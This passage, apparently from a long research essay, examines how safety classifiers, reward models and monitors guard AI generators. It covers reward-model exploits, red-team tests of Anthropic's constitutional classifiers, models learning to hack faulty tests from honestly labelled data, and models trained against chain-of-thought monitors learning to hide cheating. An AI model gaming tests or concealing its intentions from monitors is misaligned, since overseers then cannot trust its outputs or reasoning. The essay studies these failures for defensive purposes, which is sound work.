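The argument also assumes that the classifier and generator use equal computation. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 words of reasoning before a 200-word answer, and a classifier of the same size reads only the answer. The classifier does about a fiftieth of the computation. It may have learned every fact the generator used without working out what follows from them. A developer can let the classifier reason at length too, but then each verdict takes about as much computation as the answer.

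The classifier also has to use the information it has learned. Researchers at OpenAI tried to measure this by comparing the flaws a model can detect with the flaws it points out when prompted, a difference they called the discriminator-critique gap. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike writes that the gap was surprisingly small but didn't shrink as models grew. A classifier trained on labels should do better than a model that is only prompted, though the labels may not train it to use everything it has learned.

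The argument also does not cover dangers that neither model has learned about. If neither has learned that two medicines are dangerous together, the generator can recommend the combination and the classifier will pass it.

### When the classifier is smaller or weaker

A reward model's size alone is a poor guide to its robustness. Bukharin and colleagues also used their 8-billion-parameter attacker against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the attacker's answer was worse than the answer the reward model had scored lower in 100%, 83% and 79% of the cases they checked, respectively. Overtraining a generator on the same reward models succeeded in only 18–24% of cases. The largest reward model gave high scores to answers without punctuation, a flaw that a far smaller model could have learned to mark down. Four people judged only 50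 answers per method, so the differences between the three models are uncertain.

A classifier weaker than the generator faces a limit that better training can't remove. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters outside a language model can't catch everything harmful in the worst case.

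A classifier weaker than the generator may still be good enough for a particular use. Recognising a forbidden subject can take much less ability than writing expertly about it, and a developer can improve the classifier whenever someone finds a failure.

### Making the classifier harder to exploit

A stricter threshold is the easiest remedy. It blocks unsafe outputs that the classifier was unsure about, but not those it confidently judged safe. A rule that accepts an image as a digit only at 99.9% confidence would still accept the images from 2014. Using a stricter threshold in training can also push the generator towards refusing.

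Fresh labels deal with confident mistakes better, because labelling the current generator's outputs tends to reveal the mistakes that training has made common. Suppose a mistake makes up one in 50,000 of the base generator's outputs. A sample of 1,000 would have about a 2% chance of including it. If training raises its share to 5%, a new sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 examples, enough for people to notice and correct it.

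*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback and then training the generator again. Overoptimisation tended to fall with each round, but by less each time. Restarting the generator from the base model each round was the most reliable choice, since generators that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover. The method is still weak against rare harms, because a harm that occurs in one in 50,000 outputs after training will probably not appear in the new feedback sample either.

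Adversarial training deliberately looks for bad answers that the classifier scores highly, as Redwood did with human contractors. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search, and a generator trained on their improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps before its quality declined. The procedure took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer would have seen little sign of the improvement there. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. The method also relies on disagreement between reward models, so it misses any bad answer that they all score highly.

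*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that generators trained on adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the base generator in KL divergence, and that a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. *HARVE* (2026) repairs reward models without retraining them. Many reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of internal numbers. The researchers used a small set of good and exploitative answers to find the patterns in these numbers that go with exploits, then removed the part of the weights that responded to them. This made eight reward models more robust and preserved their general ability.

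A generator can also help train the classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that image classifiers became more robust when they trained on images generated by a diffusion model and learned to match its internal representations.

All these methods need someone to recognise a bad output. AI critics can help people do this by pointing out possible flaws. Leike reports that people found 50% more flaws with a critic's help than without it, although the model was no better than people at the task and the task wasn't hard for them. He suggests that the people may not have been very careful, or that even fairly weak models are good at noticing random flaws. A gain of this size is useful but limited, since someone who finds 40% of flaws alone would find 60% with help. The result also doesn't measure how well critics find flaws that a generator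 has learned to hide.

### Reusing the generator's own computations

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers that reuse the generator's calculations, an approach Redwood had proposed but never built. Using the small Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The researchers instead built classifiers from Sonnet's internal numbers, called activations. One version retrains a copy of Sonnet's last layer to judge safety. Another, a linear probe, converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability.

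The retrained layer, with an estimated overhead of 4.25%, slightly outperformed a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25%. The best probes had an overhead of about 0.1% and performed about as well as a separate classifier with an overhead of 2%. The overheads for the retrained layer and this kind of probe are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential. The classifiers judged only prompts, and nobody had yet attacked them directly.

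This design largely meets Redwood's conditions. The classifier has access to the generator's knowledge and the results of its effort, although a probe can use only what a weighted sum of the activations captures. Training the generator on the probe's score could undermine this advantage, because training changes those activations. The generator might learn to represent harmful content differently, which would improve its score without making its outputs less harmful.

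Classifiers that use little compute also work well as a first stage before slower ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a quick test rejected most candidates and slower tests examined the rest. Cunningham and colleagues found that putting a probe or a retrained layer in front of their most compute-intensive classifier cut the compute used more than tenfold, with little loss of performance.

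### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-documented case of smaller models guarding a larger one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are trained. The developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what is forbidden. A language model then writes examples of both kinds, other models translate and paraphrase them to add variety, and the classifiers learn from the result. To cover a new danger, the developers can change the list and generate new examples. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway.

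In more than 3,000 hours of testing, invited attackers looked for a single strategy that would make a prototype guarded by classifiers answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. None got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. A later version refused over 95% of attack attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. This version increased refusals by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%.

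*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four newer versions. It counts a serious failure when one strategy gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the earlier design | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads the answer with its request | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
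| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Most of the last reduction in compute comes from replacing the small classifier with a probe. In the third system, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the system uses 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. In the fourth, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the third system's.

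Adding the probe to a classifier also improves accuracy because the two make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 2% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 0.04% of attacks get past both, compared with 2% if they miss the same attacks. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two separate classifiers, which used more compute. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

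The refusal rate had already fallen to 0.073% with the earlier design, so much of the improvement from 0.38% may be due to retraining and a different threshold, not the new architecture. The robustness figures are also imprecise. The final system failed once in 198,000 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 failures per thousand. That interval includes the earlier design's rate of 0.019 per thousand, so the final system may not be more robust, although it clearly needs much less compute.

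The final system's larger classifier is built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and guards the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the system without finding a strategy that got all eight questions answered in detail. This is good evidence that a weaker classifier can protect a stronger generator from human attackers on a narrow subject. But the testers attacked a fixed generator. A generator trained to score well on the classifier would make far more attempts than the testers' 198,000 and would learn from each one.

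## Why correct labels on every training output may still not give a safe generator

Overoptimisation and deliberate attacks both depend on a classifier's mistakes. But even if the developer correctly labels every output the generator learns from and discards every unsafe one, the generator can still be unsafe. This is because each label records only whether that output is safe, and the generator learns far more than that from the output.

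### What a passed output carries besides its verdict

ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to produce a cheating model from training data that contained no cheating. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and a set of programming problems. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by recognising the faulty test's input and returning the wrong answer that the test expected. The team called such a program a hack.

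In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to hack, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then drew ten programs for each problem, picked an honest one wherever there was one, and fine-tuned the model on these programs without that instruction. This made the model hack more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in during training, the model hacked less often than before.

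To see whether bad labels explained the effect, one of the researchers checked many of the 146 training examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judging model had missed. The team had also seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version, where the model picks one of two ready-made programs and nobody has to judge what counts as a hack.

The most likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one response, the model considered adding a special condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote an honest function. The labels covered only the programs, but fine-tuning makes every word of a response more likely, including the reasoning about hacking.

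Alex Turner, one of the three researchers, interprets the result as a sign that training strengthens the computations that led to an output, however the output itself was judged. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* objected that training strengthens whichever computation most easily produces the text, which may not be the one that originally produced it.

Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model can pick up a trait from text that another model wrote, even if the text seems unrelated to the trait. This is supposed to depend on the two models sharing a starting point, so Turner's team fine-tuned other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest programs. Afterwards, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when the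 team left the instruction in, so subliminal learning doesn't fully explain the effect. It may still contribute for GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

The GPT-4.1 results make sense if the honest programs teach a model both to think about hacking and not to do it. A model that seldom considers hacking mostly learns to think about it, while a model that hacks constantly only has left to learn not to do it.

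Filtering might also have skewed the data. If the filter discards problems on which the model always hacks, the remaining problems are ones where hacking was awkward, and talk of hacking there may mean the model is strongly inclined to hack. Drawing ten programs per problem limits this skew. If every problem had a hack rate of 28%, all ten programs would be hacks for only about three problems in a million, so the filter would have dropped only problems with a much higher rate.

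The experiment is small and covers only one task. The researchers think the mechanism almost certainly isn't why today's leading models cheat on tests. They also report that training on honest programs produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A commenter called that comparison misleading, because only the model trained on hacks had the instruction in place during training. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would settle most of the argument. Several readers asked for this experiment, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable. Even so, the result is a clean counterexample to the idea that correct labels on final answers determine the direction in which training moves a model.

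*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a fix in which the developer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented three narrow sets of bad examples from making a model bad in general, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour. The method also protected against subliminal transfer. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version that picks one of three such prompts at random for each example and puts it before the user's first message. A plausible explanation is that a model in training ties the trait to the instruction if there is one, and otherwise makes it part of its normal behaviour.

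*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation becomes unreliable when the instruction doesn't bring out the trait. For example, safety-trained models refused to write hate speech even when the prompt asked for it, and inoculation later failed to suppress hate speech. The developer also has to name the trait in advance, but a developer who sees only correct, safe outputs has no particular reason to suspect one.

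### Unsafe outputs from safe parts

A generator can also combine safe things into an unsafe one. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this on image generators in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model repeatedly, changing the share of training images that the safety classifier LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe. Each model generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit violence, nudity, hate and other unsafe material, and LlavaGuard then classified them.

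| Training images | Text encoder | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% flagged | T5-Gemma | 26.4% |
| 5% flagged | T5-Gemma | 25.5% |
| 1.2% flagged (the unfiltered collection) | T5-Gemma | 20.6% |
| None flagged | T5-Gemma | 16.6% |
| None flagged by any of four classifiers | T5-Gemma | 13.6% |
| None flagged, real web images | T5-Gemma | 23.1% |
| None flagged | SafeCLIP | 9.6% |

Filtering reduced the share of unsafe pictures with no measurable loss in picture quality. That share depended on the proportion of unsafe images in the training data. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe pictures when they were among 8 million images and 26.2% when they were among 1 million. But when the developer removed every flagged image, the unsafe rate only fell from 20.6% to 16.6%. The paper describes the step from 1.2% in the training data to 20.6% in the output as a 17-fold amplification,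 which is a bit misleading because 16.6% of the pictures would have been unsafe even without the flagged images.

On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data. The remaining 16.6% therefore comes almost entirely from people asking for unsafe pictures, and a user who never asks for them wouldn't notice any difference between the models.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator composes unsafe pictures out of individually safe ones. A model that has learned to draw a crowd, a rope and a frightened face can put them in one scene. They reach this conclusion by ruling out other explanations. Unsafe images that the filter missed explain little of the problem. Only 1.0% of the images that passed the filter were flagged by at least two of three other classifiers, and discarding every image that any of the four flagged lowered the generator's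 unsafe rate by just 3 percentage points. The use of AI-generated training images doesn't explain it either, because training on real images raised the rate.

The text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers that guide the image generator, also contributes to the problem but doesn't fully explain it. Someone else had already trained the encoder, so filtering the images didn't change it. When the team replaced the default encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of the CLIP model trained to unlearn unsafe content, the rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so about 2 of those 7 points came from changing to CLIP and 5 from its safety training. But when the team kept the default encoder and deleted the direction in its output that seemed to represent unsafe content, the rate didn't fall.

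An argument by elimination is weaker than a direct demonstration. A better test would withhold a harmless ingredient, such as ropes, from training and check whether the pictures that need it disappear. The breakdown by type of harm does support the same conclusion. Nudity and sexual content rose and fell with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm hardly changed with it. A model probably has to see nudity to draw it well, whereas a humiliating scene is an arrangement of ordinary people and objects. The fully filtered model's unsafe rate is also uncertain, ranging from about 9% to 19% depending on which of the four classifiers judged the pictures.

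The team then fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The cleanest model's unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, including the unsafe ones.

For text, filtering can even make a generator less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model only on pages that scored 0. After the model had ordinary safety training and then some training on harmless school mathematics, harmful requests succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all the pages. The researchers think the filtered model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. Rewriting the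 harmful pages as careful explanations instead of deleting them lowered the figure to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and then of moral instruction lowered it to 20.0%.

### Inputs that training never reached

Even if every label is correct, the labels may fit more than one rule, and the generator may learn the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner, which earned full reward just as visiting the spheres in the right order did. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties, although it could see them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an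 agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had been during training.

Language models can also learn the wrong goal from correct examples. Shah and colleagues gave one ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then computed the answer. When they asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" because it had learned to ask something before answering. This mistake is harmless, but the agent with the bad partner did worse than one that stood still, because it competently pursued the wrong goal.

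More varied training can fix such a fault. In another of their examples, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained in episodes of 25 steps kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, because it had rarely been in that situation during training. Training in episodes of 100 steps solved the problem. But the developer has to know which situation is missing, or cover so many that the missing one is included by chance.

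Random sampling is unlikely to turn up rare failures. If a generator does something unsafe once in a million outputs, a training set the size of Redwood's (166,210 examples) has about a 15% chance of containing even one case. Ruling out a rate that high in the finished generator takes about 3 million correctly labelled outputs with no failures. Measuring a rate takes even more outputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million samples. For one in a million, the same formula gives 100 million.

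These rates matter because people use the systems so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that fails on one query in a million and answers a million queries a day produces one harmful output a day on average. They also gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

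Some of that rise could come from errors by the classifier that judged the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would count 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low figure implies that the classifier wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. If it was equally accurate on Llama's, real harmful answers still account for about two thirds of the requests.

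Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such rates from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal calculations so that it often gives harmful answers, sample from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. An answer with probability 1 in 10 under the altered model and 1 in 10,000 under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method fails when the altered model gives different kinds of harmful answers from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests a related approach with 1,024 labelled samples. Where the altered model's failures hardly overlapped with the original's, the importance-sampling estimates fell far below the true count, or far above it when one rare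 failure appeared in the sample.

Kim and colleagues found that failures cluster. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the mistakes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made came from variants where two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. The model could work out that half of 168 is 84, then give two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A developer who finds such a cluster can label many examples of it and probably fix it. Random labelling would mostly cover variants the model already got right.

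Training doesn't target these clusters unless someone designs it to. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that training minimises the average loss, which rare inputs hardly affect. Redwood's contractors searched for failures directly, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that such a search can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones if it explores the wrong kind of input.

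### Harm that no single output shows

A classifier that judges one output at a time can label every output correctly and still miss harm that comes from combining them. If two outputs are harmless apart but harmful together, the classifier can either pass both and allow the harm, or block one and lose its harmless uses. Splitting can hide the harm completely, since anyone can turn a message into two strings of digits that each look random but add up to the message. Quantity can also create harm. Ten thousand letters of complaint sent to a newspaper under invented names are a fraud, although each letter might pass on its own.

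Whether an output is safe also depends on who receives it, as with the advice on setting off a pyrotechnic charge. If one in 10,000 people who ask for directions to a particular house is a stalker, the directions are safe to give to the other 9,999 but not to the stalker, so no single label is right for everyone. The developer still has to choose one as policy, and if the choice is "safe", a generator that follows the policy perfectly will sometimes help the stalker.

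When a system takes actions, the harm from an action may come later. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated woodcutter that earned a point for each tree it felled. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best strategy was to cut slowly when they were scarce. As the agent got better at felling, it cleared nearly every tree in most runs, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In runs where the trees couldn't regrow from nothing, it wiped them out permanently. The agent received the correct reward for every tree it felled, but felling too many left it fewer to fell later.

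Developers can respond by judging longer stretches, as Anthropic did when its classifier began to read each answer with the conversation around it. This deals with pieces collected in one conversation, but not with pieces that somebody collects through several accounts or from several companies' systems. Judging longer stretches also leaves fewer labels to learn from. An agent that takes 200 steps and is judged only at the end supplies one label instead of 200, and somebody still has to work out which step caused the trouble.

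### Learning to hide

Grading the reasoning as well as the program may not be enough to fix GPT-4o-mini's thoughts about hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model for passing this kind of check can teach it to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while it continues to cheat.

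*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that a model can learn to disguise its reasoning without anything like a plot against the monitor. The model is maximising its reward, as in any other training, and the reward now includes the monitor's verdict. If the monitor misses disguised reasoning, that reasoning receives full reward.

Cheating that a model never mentions can become more common even if the monitor is right about everything it sees. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 attempts at a set of tasks are honest, 15 are cheats that it discusses openly, and 5 are cheats that it never mentions. The monitor correctly flags the 15. Honest attempts pass the tests half the time, and cheats always pass. If training keeps only the attempts that pass both the tests and the monitor, 40 honest attempts and 5 silent cheats survive, so silent cheats are now 11% of the total.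 If each new version of the model reproduces the mix of attempts that survived the previous round, the ratio of silent cheats to honest attempts doubles every round. After four rounds, half of the model's attempts are silent cheats, and the monitor flags none of them.

Using the monitor once, to clean a fixed set of examples, does much less damage. Removing the 15 open cheats raises the share of silent ones from 5% to 5.9%, and it rises no further. Using the monitor only to watch a model, and never to train it, puts no pressure on the model to hide its cheating. One of the researchers on the GPT-4o-mini experiment remarked that the results seem to recommend training against a monitor that detects suspicious intentions, and added that this is "the forbidden technique".

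### Learning from labelled text instead of a score

The case for labels is strongest when training doesn't reward the generator for its score. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that reinforcement learning is inherently adversarial because it rewards the learner for exploiting any flaw in its rater. A model that learns to predict text has no such incentive. If 99% of its training text shows good behaviour and 1% bad, it should behave well about 99% of the time on similar inputs. The classifier also has an easier job, since it only has to be right about a fixed collection of text, whereas a rater in reinforcement learning has to be right about whatever outputs the learner finds to raise its score.

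The essay favours labelling bad text over deleting it, and experiments by Maini and colleagues support this. They inserted a special marker at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages, so that the model learned to associate the marker with harm. When the model wrote, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations that seemed most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten pages, refusals and moral instruction, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 8.4%, from 38.8% for the model trained on raw text. When the marker was introduced only in later fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded. The results are for one small model, but a difference of that size is hard to dismiss.

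The argument answers the concealment problem, because training a model to predict text does not reward it for getting past a monitor. The model will still copy any silent misconduct that the labels missed, at about the rate it occurs in the training data. The argument partly answers the problem of unsafe combinations. A model trained on labelled examples of harm can recognise a harmful combination as it writes one, which a model trained only on safe text may be unable to do.

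Correct labels on every training output don't account for what else a generator can learn from the outputs that pass. GPT-4o-mini learned to hack through ordinary prediction of filtered text, with no score to maximize, which is a direct counterexample to the claim that a model learns the behaviour shown in its training data. Labels also miss harm spread over many outputs, because each label covers only one passage, just as each verdict covers only one answer.

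New and rare inputs are also a problem. The essay's author accepts that a model may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training text, but replies that every learning system has this weakness and that more capable models tend to cope better. For the remaining failures, the author suggests taking a majority vote among several models, or several runs of one model. As with repeated verdicts from one judge, this works well only if the mistakes are unrelated. Kim and colleagues took majority votes of up to 24 answers from the same model, and the mistakes that survived were the ones it made repeatedly on the same inputs. Voting therefore doesn't remove a systematic fault like the one with two sevenths.
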